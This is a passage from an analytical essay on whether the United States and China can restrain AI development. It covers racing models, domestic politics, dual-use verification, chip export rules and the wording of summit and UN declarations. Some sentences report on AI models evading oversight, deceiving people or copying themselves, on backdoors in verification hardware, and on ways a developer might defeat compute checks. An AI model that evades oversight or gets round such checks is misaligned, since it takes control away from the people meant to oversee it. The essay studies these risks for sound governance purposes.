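Roussel and colleagues calculate similar thresholds for a pause on superintelligence, here meaning AI far beyond human ability. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a joint pause is stable once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. A state would pause whatever its rival did only if the harm were about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds,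 a state's decision depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause too. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.8.

Anything that makes second place more bearable therefore makes restraint easier. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that second place would be bearable for a nuclear power. He doubts that AGI would let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off any network, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. Fearon's argument can encourage restraint only if leaders accept it,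 and Trump's remark that beating China is the main thing in the AI race suggests he puts a high value on being first.

Sarah Kreps raises a different doubt. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows how close the other is, and that restraint could prolong it. Miles Brundage answers that rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, as companies already do. Brundage's argument is stronger where the danger is an accident or loss of control, because finishing quickly would not make a carelessly built system safer. Kreps's argument applies better to the danger of war through miscalculation, though more openness might reduce that danger without faster development.

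Governments may also undervalue joint restraint because they never consider it. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, then recommended that Britain build. He did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### Seeing whether the other side complies

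In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn that monitoring AI would require intrusion into military and commercial secrets. Even if governments solved this problem, more information wouldn't necessarily make them safer, because Armstrong and colleagues found that it can increase the danger.

One version of the model has two teams with maximum enmity. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, and dropping every precaution would add 1 to its score. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is about 33 per cent. If each knows both capabilities, the risk is about 42 per cent, because a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

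Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model two firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping their capabilities level with safety research.

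Whether the firms can sustain permanent pacing or constant racing depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster would strike during a race. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain pacing but not constant racing, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while. Between these limits, they could sustain either. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

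Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm can hide its progress for a fixed time. In the middle range, the firms can keep pacing only if this delay is short enough, because a longer one would let a firm that secretly races build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Outside that range the length of the delay makes no difference, since pacing is impossible below it and possible above it.

The two models disagree because their players can use information in different ways. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and fear of that response restrains them. Governments that have agreed on a limit are more like the firms. They need to know whether the other side is keeping to the limit, and early enough to respond. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, similarly lists the ability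 to tell cooperation from defection as a condition for reciprocity. An inspection could do harm if it revealed only that the rival had nearly caught up.

### Governments and their companies

So far each country has been treated as a single player, but neither government builds frontier models itself. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a negotiator as playing at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and one with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. He calls the set of agreements that could win enough support at home a "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

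Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it can't deliver what it promised. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. An American president who promised a limit on training frontier models might likewise find that Congress would not legislate or that companies had moved the work abroad. Putnam's argument also applies outside democracies. In Japan in 1930, the armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. Chinese leaders have more power over their companies, but they too need ministries and local officials to carry out their promises.

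A rival may be unable to tell the two kinds of defection apart. If an American company secretly exceeded the limit, Beijing might reasonably suspect that Washington had allowed it, and start racing. Leaders also can't bind their successors, as Jervis points out and as the revocation of Biden's order on AI shows.

Putnam's main case, however, shows how an agreement abroad can overcome resistance at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to remove controls on oil prices. They kept almost all their promises. A minority in each government had already wanted the promised policy, and foreign demands helped that minority win. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant but "let himself be pushed" into spending he privately favoured.

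Some AI companies might play a similar part. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development at the frontier, and that the heads of several rival American firms supported the idea. More than 1,300 people had signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing development. A president who wanted a limit would therefore have allies in the industry, but how far they would go is uncertain. An executive can favour a slower pace in general and still oppose a limit that stops the company's next model. Critics also suspect that leading firms want rules that protect their profits. Vaynman and Volpe propose using that motive to form a "cartel" of leading states and companies with common standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Firms would join partly to gain government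 customers and avoid exclusion from profitable markets.

### What the illustration leaves out

The illustration has only two players. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, going from two teams to four raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out developers elsewhere, though there are still few of them.

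The game also has the two governments choose only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and choose again. Jervis recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. But retaliation works only while there are later rounds. In a model by Abraham and colleagues, countries choose repeatedly until someone builds AGI, which ends the game. Cooperation is easier in this model if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and slower development brings large benefits in the meantime. Governments might therefore find it hardest to restrain themselves when they think AGI is near.

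Nobody knows the odds, either. A government that gave equal weight to the lower pair of figures (5 and 10 per cent) and the higher pair (15 and 20 per cent) would estimate 10 and 15 per cent. A lone racer's payoff would then be exactly 0, on the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so one new scientific report could change the government's choice. The odds may also change as development continues. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that accumulate during development could create conditions for cooperation.

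Finally, the illustration assumes that joint restraint removes the whole risk. Suppose instead that an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe remained even if both governments held back, because of other developers or models already in use. Joint restraint would then be worth −8, while a lone racer would still get −5 with chances of 15 and 20 per cent, so the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. A weak limit may therefore fail both because it leaves more danger and because it gives each side less reason to keep it.

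### What recognition of risk supplies

Shared recognition provides the argument's premise that both governments think the danger is large. It also gives them some reason to accept that neither can remove the danger alone, if they fear a common danger rather than each other's weapons.

Recognizing shared risks makes racing less attractive to governments, but it does not by itself make joint restraint worth more to them than a lead in AI. The value of a lead also depends on what each government fears the other would do with one, and two governments can agree completely about the risk of losing control of AI while they prepare for a war over Taiwan. Nor does recognition by itself let either government see whether the other complies, or give it power over its own companies. At most, it gives them a motive to fund inspection tools and pass laws.

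In the models by Roussel and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh, a player may restrain itself without trusting or promptly observing its rival if the danger is great enough. At lower levels of concern, two governments can still make statements, hold talks and warn each other of incidents, even in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither has to give up much or stop racing. Shared recognition should therefore help rivals take these early steps toward cooperation fairly easily, but they should tend to stall when somebody proposes a limit.

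## Why AI's civilian uses make limits hard to agree and check

Two governments that agreed to limit military AI would still want their hospitals, banks and factories to use the technology. Each would need a way to check that its rival's supposedly civilian AI was not for military use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian use, so civilian uses do not by themselves rule out a deal.

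### Too little or too much

Vaynman and Volpe use "dual-use" to describe technology with both civilian and military uses. They argue that two properties of a technology affect whether governments can agree to limit it.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, but a fermentation tank looks the same whether it is making a vaccine or a biological weapon.

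Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Aircraft are more integrated than nuclear reactors, for example, because they do many jobs almost everywhere rather than a few jobs in a few guarded places.

Inspectors have to go closer when observers can't tell a technology's military and civilian uses apart from a distance. If the technology is also highly integrated, they learn things unrelated to the agreement. Suppose two countries ban armed drones but allow unarmed ones. Satellite photographs show each side the other's drone factories, but not what the drones will carry. Inspectors inside a factory could find out, but they would also see motors, batteries and production methods that the army's other drones rely on. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone".

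| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range rockets since 1970: limits, with several ways to check them | Warships, tanks: limits, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: limits, with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, spacecraft since 1970: almost no limits |

They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. Some changed over time and were counted more than once, which made 29 cases. By their count, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. They scored the technologies themselves, knowing how the negotiations had ended, so the fit may look somewhat better than it is.

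The history of rockets is more persuasive than the count. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and warheads, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviets kept their missiles in underground silos and launched satellites on larger rockets from well-known sites above ground. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Politics had changed too, since both sides now had comparable arsenals. Still, the case suggests that engineers and generals can make a technology easier to control without meaning to.

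By contrast, three rounds of US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed might "create an unacceptable risk" by disclosing secrets.

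### Where AI belongs on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect any sign of military use to be in a system's code, and governments to refuse to show that code because doing so might expose other weapons and products. This is a forecast, since AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. They left out technologies that are only parts of weapons, such as microprocessors, or that only make weapons work better, such as electricity. Governments have not agreed to limit those technologies either, but Vaynman and Volpe think this proves little, because rivals had little to gain from limits.

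"AI" also covers several things that an agreement could limit separately. One is advanced chips, which officials can try to count because they are physical objects that few factories can make. Counting them does not show what they are for, since the chips that train a model for weapons design may be identical to the ones that train a translation program. A limit on the total number of chips would be easier to check than a limit on their uses, because inspectors would not need to know what each chip was for. But it could also leave fewer chips for civilian users such as hospitals and banks.

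Even counting chips is difficult. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The United States had its own export law and the seller's records to help trace those chips, but an inspector in a rival's territory might have neither.

Model weights fit the dead zone best. They are stored as files, so someone can copy them and leave the originals in place. The same weights can help a doctor or a military planner, depending on what instructions the user types. An inspector with full access could steal the weights, which are what the developer most wants to protect. Publishing them removes the secret, but then nobody can recall the copies.

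A large training run is easier to detect, because satellites might well find the data centre. Satellite images could not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a developer might also divide a run among several sites. As with chips, governments could limit the size of a run but not its purpose. They would have to lower the limit as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computation.

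Limits on weapons are easier to check when they cover the machine rather than its software. Governments have counted tanks and missiles under earlier treaties and could count armed drones. But a drone that waits for a pilot's order can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update might remove the need for that order. Vaynman and Volpe also found that drones themselves became harder to limit after about 2006, as cheap civilian models spread.

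The dead zone argument seems right about model weights and the software inside weapons, but too pessimistic about chips and large training runs, as long as governments are willing to restrict civilian projects along with military ones.

### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian material stays in civilian use.

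Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. American intelligence concluded in 1963 that the plutonium route to a weapon was at first "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could still accept intrusive inspections because nuclear technology has so few uses. An inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but this worry was limited to nuclear technology. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

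Inspecting an AI data centre would reveal much more than inspecting a nuclear site, since a bank, a hospital and an army might all rent computers there. Nuclear inspectors can also weigh uranium and plutonium, and if some is missing, they know that someone may have diverted it. That check doesn't work for an AI model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

A limit on frontier models would also restrain different countries. The United States and the Soviet Union used the treaty mainly to restrain others while keeping their own arsenals, but a limit on frontier models would restrain the two leading countries, the United States and China. The closest AI equivalent to the treaty would be a deal in which those two kept dangerous models away from everyone else. That might suit both of them, but not the governments that already complain of exclusion.

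### The biological treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and weapons to deliver them. Whether a laboratory complies therefore depends heavily on the purpose of its work, but the drafters provided no inspectors to check that purpose.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. It then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

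Negotiators later spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies. These two arguments match the two parts of the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. In their data, the convention is the only agreement in the dead zone.

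AI would be harder to ban than biological weapons in one respect. No major power doubts AI's military value, whereas American officials doubted that of biological weapons when President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969. But cheating on an AI ban might be easier to notice, because training a frontier model still takes a very large data centre, while a state can grow a dangerous pathogen in a small laboratory.

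The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 may be more encouraging, because governments accepted intrusive inspections even though industry uses chemicals widely. Companies pressed for limits on those inspections to protect their trade secrets. Chemical weapons had only a narrow role in most armed forces, so inspectors could learn little about other weapons. Wide commercial use alone therefore need not prevent inspection, but AI is a harder case because armies also use it widely.

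### Sharing benefits while denying capability

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A supplier of AI has more difficulty separating peaceful uses from harmful ones. India still had to extract the plutonium and build a device, but someone who receives a capable general model may get help with both medicine and cyberattacks from the same file.

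The United States has mostly dealt with the conflict by denying China the hardware. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule on AI chips. It took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the existing controls on physical shipments did not prevent. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

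Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and qualifies for an exemption. The US government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule aims to undermine the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

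The rule on rented computing power applies according to who owns the customer, regardless of whether the customer is training a model for a hospital or an army. Officials therefore don't have to distinguish civilian from military uses, but they also withhold the civilian benefits. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had led the American side in September's talks, so the Treasury was discussing shared AI risks with China while helping to restrict China's access to the technology.

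John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule as protection for America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against "common understandings" between the two sides, according to Xinhua (*U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

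American policy had moved in the opposite direction in January. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would review applications to export certain chips to China case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. Among other conditions, the buyer had to show adequate security procedures and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. By June the Commerce Department was also controlling access to a model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described a directive to Anthropic that required a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use, and called this unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada had gone to court, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

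On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls in a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would bar companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of AI agents that serve national defence and core government affairs. Other technologies would need a licence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* described the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

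The commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls, mentioning systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the draft exempts technology that developers have already published as open source, which criminals can also download. The exemption fits better with a wish to protect unpublished know-how while Chinese models spread abroad. It may also reflect officials' inability to take back a published model. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and some exporters had to register their transfers in the meantime.

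China's draft also exempts access to models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign customer who uses a model this way gets its answers but not its weights, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut the customer off. Someone who rents chips can train a new model and keep it, which helps explain why American officials treat remote access to chips differently. Supplying answers without weights may be the best available way to share benefits while withholding some capabilities, though the customer still depends on a foreign supplier.

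### Safety work that rivals could share

Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology for a weapon without sharing the weapon itself. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. These were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for AI safety research that rivals could share with similarly little risk. It compares four areas by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

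| Area of cooperation | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

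Protocols ranked best because experts can write down what both sides already know, such as good ways to secure model weights or a common definition of an AI incident. Shared infrastructure is riskier, since a partner could use a joint computing cluster for other projects or hide a backdoor in it. Evaluations also carry risk because testers need special techniques to draw out a model's full abilities. A rival that learned a new technique could use it to improve its own models, much as telling models to "think step by step" once improved their results on many tasks. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks may also reveal what specialists know about those subjects.

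The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They also leave out benefits. This omission matters most for protocols, since cooperation that draws only on common knowledge is safe partly because it may change very little.

American and Chinese scientists already work together more than their governments do. From 2017 to 2022, American AI safety researchers had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although they wrote most of their papers without foreign co-authors.

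### Checking an agreement about AI

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work together on verification at fairly low risk, while Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse the inspections that verifying AI would require. Both can be right, because rivals can develop verification methods together without letting each other inspect their AI systems. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This work helped both sides accept the checks for a treaty they had signed in 1974 but had not yet ratified.

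*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into three goals: finding the computers, checking that known computers are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are genuine. It uses the amount of computation as a stand-in for danger. Restricting dangerous development directly would be better, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define such development in a treaty.

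In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking how developers train AI models. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights at that moment. The developer would keep a full record of its training. Inspectors would take a sample of chips, match their fingerprints to the record, and repeat short stretches of training to see whether they get the same weights. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, since a developer could otherwise train a model on unregistered ones.

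A manufacturer could defeat such a scheme by building a backdoor into the chips, and a developer could do so by disguising forbidden work as repeated calculations. A model may also give slightly different outputs when run twice, which makes small discrepancies hard to interpret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines responses to each of these problems and ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. It proposes six layers of verification, because a cheat who gets past one may be caught by another.

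Researchers have demonstrated some of the methods needed to check limits on AI. The British and American safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, but they are allies. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private, and cryptographic methods that let a developer prove a test result without revealing the model's weights. They judge that methods for verifying how chips are used are at an early stage, and that mathematical proofs of safe behaviour are inadequate for language models. Chips would also need protection against physical tampering by a government that owns the building they are in. There is no public sign that the United States and China have tried any of these methods on each other's data centres.

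If the methods worked, they could make AI easier to control than Vaynman and Volpe expect, because their theory assumes that monitoring technology stays the same. An inspector who receives only a "yes" or "no" about the size of a training run learns much less than one who reads the code. Each side would still have to trust the device that gives the answer, which is a good reason to design it jointly and let outsiders search it for backdoors.

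Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing the dead zone should agree on how to behave rather than on what they may possess. Two rivals might, for example, promise not to use AI against each other's power grids. Neither would have to open its data centres to inspectors, but each could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards could be tolerable for a cyberattack whose damage engineers can repair within days, but it would be a poor safeguard against a model that had escaped everyone's control.

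## What rivals signed at the AI summits and the United Nations

Governments at the AI summits and the United Nations have agreed on wording, mostly about civilian AI. They have not agreed to limit anything, so they have not had to solve the problem of inspection. A note at the head of the Paris summit's statement, in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), restricts it to civil uses "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and the UN resolutions contain similar exclusions. These texts therefore do not cover what rivals fear from each other's armed forces. The wording on civilian AI has changed a good deal since 2023.

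### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China but not Russia, endorsed the declaration from the first summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities" in areas such as health, education and clean energy, then turns to its risks.

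The signatories treated everyday harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, separately from the dangers of frontier models. They said these dangers could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might not act as people want. Their main concerns were cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that amplify disinformation. They agreed that the result could, at worst, be "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said the difficulty was partly that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict.

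Their promises were looser than their description of the problem. They resolved to identify risks "of shared concern", build a common body of evidence, support a network of researchers and meet again in 2024. But each government would write its own policies, which might differ with "national circumstances". They also resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which lets a government decide that no action is appropriate.

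On the second day, a smaller group issued a statement on testing new models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of the leaders of ten countries and the EU, with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI. It did not include the Chinese government or any Chinese company. China had joined in identifying the problem the day before, but the United States and its partners took up the practical work without it. The statement does not show whether China declined to take part or the British hosts did not invite it.

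### Seoul, May 2024

The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration at Seoul. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement. China attended the ministers' meetings but signed neither document, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The leaders promised to "protect and promote democratic values", a pledge Beijing had little reason to sign. China also did not sign the ministers' statement, even though it does not contain that phrase. One reason may be that the ministers relied on AI safety institutes to share tests and set guidelines, and China did not yet have a recognised counterpart.

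The ministers were the most specific of the summit signatories. They identified two kinds of ability that could pose severe risks, and an engineer could design a test for each. According to their text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission".

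Chinese experts had no evident objection to such language, since the red lines scientists drew up in Beijing two months earlier already covered self-copying systems. The scientists could not commit their governments, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the wording itself kept China from signing.

The ministers also planned to set thresholds at which a model's abilities would create a severe risk without added safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The leaders listed ways their safety institutes might work together, including sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and designing tests. These plans would amount to an exchange of information, the third of the five steps of cooperation, but only among governments already on good terms.

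Sixteen companies made separate voluntary promises to set thresholds for risks they would consider unmanageable, with advice from governments. The UK government announced that the signatories included companies from China and the Middle East as well as the United States and Europe. One signatory, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, accepted the idea of thresholds at a summit where the Chinese government had not.

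### Paris, February 2025

In Paris, China signed the summit statement and the United States refused, a reversal of their earlier positions. Britain, which had started the summit series, also refused. Business Standard reported that the signatories included 58 countries, the EU and the African Union.

The signatories set out to make AI accessible, open and sustainable, to prevent a few companies from dominating the market, and to help developing countries build their own capacity. The statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, contains the word "safe" several times but mentions only one specific danger, "the risks of AI to information integrity". It does not mention chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or catastrophic harm, and it does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. The signatories commended the two earlier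 summits and "noted" the companies' promises.

Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. Neither of the two leading AI powers was among them. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and planned a network to study AI's effects on jobs.

Britain and the United States seem to have refused for different reasons. A British spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. In his Paris speech, the best guide to American thinking, Vice President Vance complained of too much regulation and too much talk of safety. The statement contained little of either, but its signatories also backed a UN panel and a UN dialogue on AI governance, which American diplomats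 later opposed.

If the British explanation was sincere, Britain did not sign partly because the text was too weak on risk. China signed, but in doing so accepted very little about risk that it had not already accepted at Bletchley. Counting signatures would therefore be a poor way to judge which governments took the dangers seriously. Digital Watch's list of signatories also includes Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), the university Sciences Po and a European consumers' organisation, which suggests that little in the statement needed a government to carry it out.

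### New Delhi, February 2026

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which came out late on Saturday, 21 February, a day later than expected. Many people had hoped the summit would help middle powers gain a share of AI's benefits, which might otherwise go mainly to a few American and Chinese companies.

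Reports give different numbers of signatories because more governments joined over the following days. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to the Indian ministry quoted in Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

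Most of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as reproduced by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, concerns access to computing, skills, science and energy efficiency. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Its section on trust recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions.

One sentence in the 2026 text seems to be adapted from the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 the signatories called deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" and of ways to address them "especially urgent". In 2026 they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence refers to "aspects" instead of "risks", leaves out ways to address them, and no longer calls the work urgent.

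The signatories mostly "take note" of the initiatives that India had prepared, such as a shared collection of tools for testing AI. Diplomats use this phrase to acknowledge that something exists without approving it or promising to take part. Russia and Ukraine could both endorse a text worded this way, and so could Israel and Iran.

### Why the named dangers disappeared

The New Delhi text may be vaguer partly because it had about three times as many signatories as Bletchley, and each could object to something. But 25 of the 27 countries whose ministers had named self-copying models and chemical weapons as dangers at Seoul also endorsed the New Delhi text. They included India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda, so developing countries had been willing to name these dangers when a host put them in a draft.

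China's presence does not explain it well either. The Seoul ministers came from nearly the same countries as the Bletchley signatories, without China, and they were more precise. China may have held the others back in 2023, but by Seoul they also had six more months of study and an interim scientific report to draw on. At Bletchley, governments had agreed on "catastrophic" harm and on problems of control even though China took part.

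American policy changed more than Chinese policy between the two texts that both powers endorsed. The Biden administration wanted safety in the Bletchley text. Trump's officials came to New Delhi to reject global governance and sell American technology, and the declaration's respect for "national sovereignty" and preference for industry-led measures suited them. The host also mattered, because Britain had called a summit on safety and India one on impact. Without the successive drafts, nobody can say how much of the difference between the texts was due to each factor, but a text that both powers endorse can clearly have substance.

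### The resolutions of March and July 2024

In 2024 the United States and China each led a UN resolution on AI, and each supported the other's. The American one came first, on 21 March. China was among its 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

*General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the United Nations' account of the meeting, reports the American ambassador's warning that AI-generated content could damage political debate in a year of many elections. The ambassador also said that AI was helping doctors find disease earlier and scientists predict floods and hurricanes, and that governments had to "govern this technology rather than have it govern us".

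The resolution, in AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), links AI's benefits and risks to the UN's seventeen development goals. Safe AI could speed progress towards all of them, while "improper or malicious" design or use could slow that progress, deepen inequality and bias, spread false information, violate privacy, and increase the risk of accidents and of threats from malicious actors. Members did not mention models that escape control or help to make weapons. They did call on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, which would be a demanding rule if it were binding. They also encouraged testing before release and ways for users to report incidents.

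China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, concentrates on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 sponsors. It repeats the American wording about improper or malicious design and use almost exactly, but replaces the American list of harms with just the statement that these "could pose potential risks and challenges". The only danger it describes at length is that poor countries will fall further behind.

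Members also had Washington in mind when they noted "with concern" that actions contrary to international law could hinder the development of AI, and called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, explained the connection to reporters that day, ABC News reported. He thanked the United States for its positive role, then demanded that it drop a proposed Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. In China's view, the rule did not foster an inclusive business environment. The Treasury issued the final rule that October.

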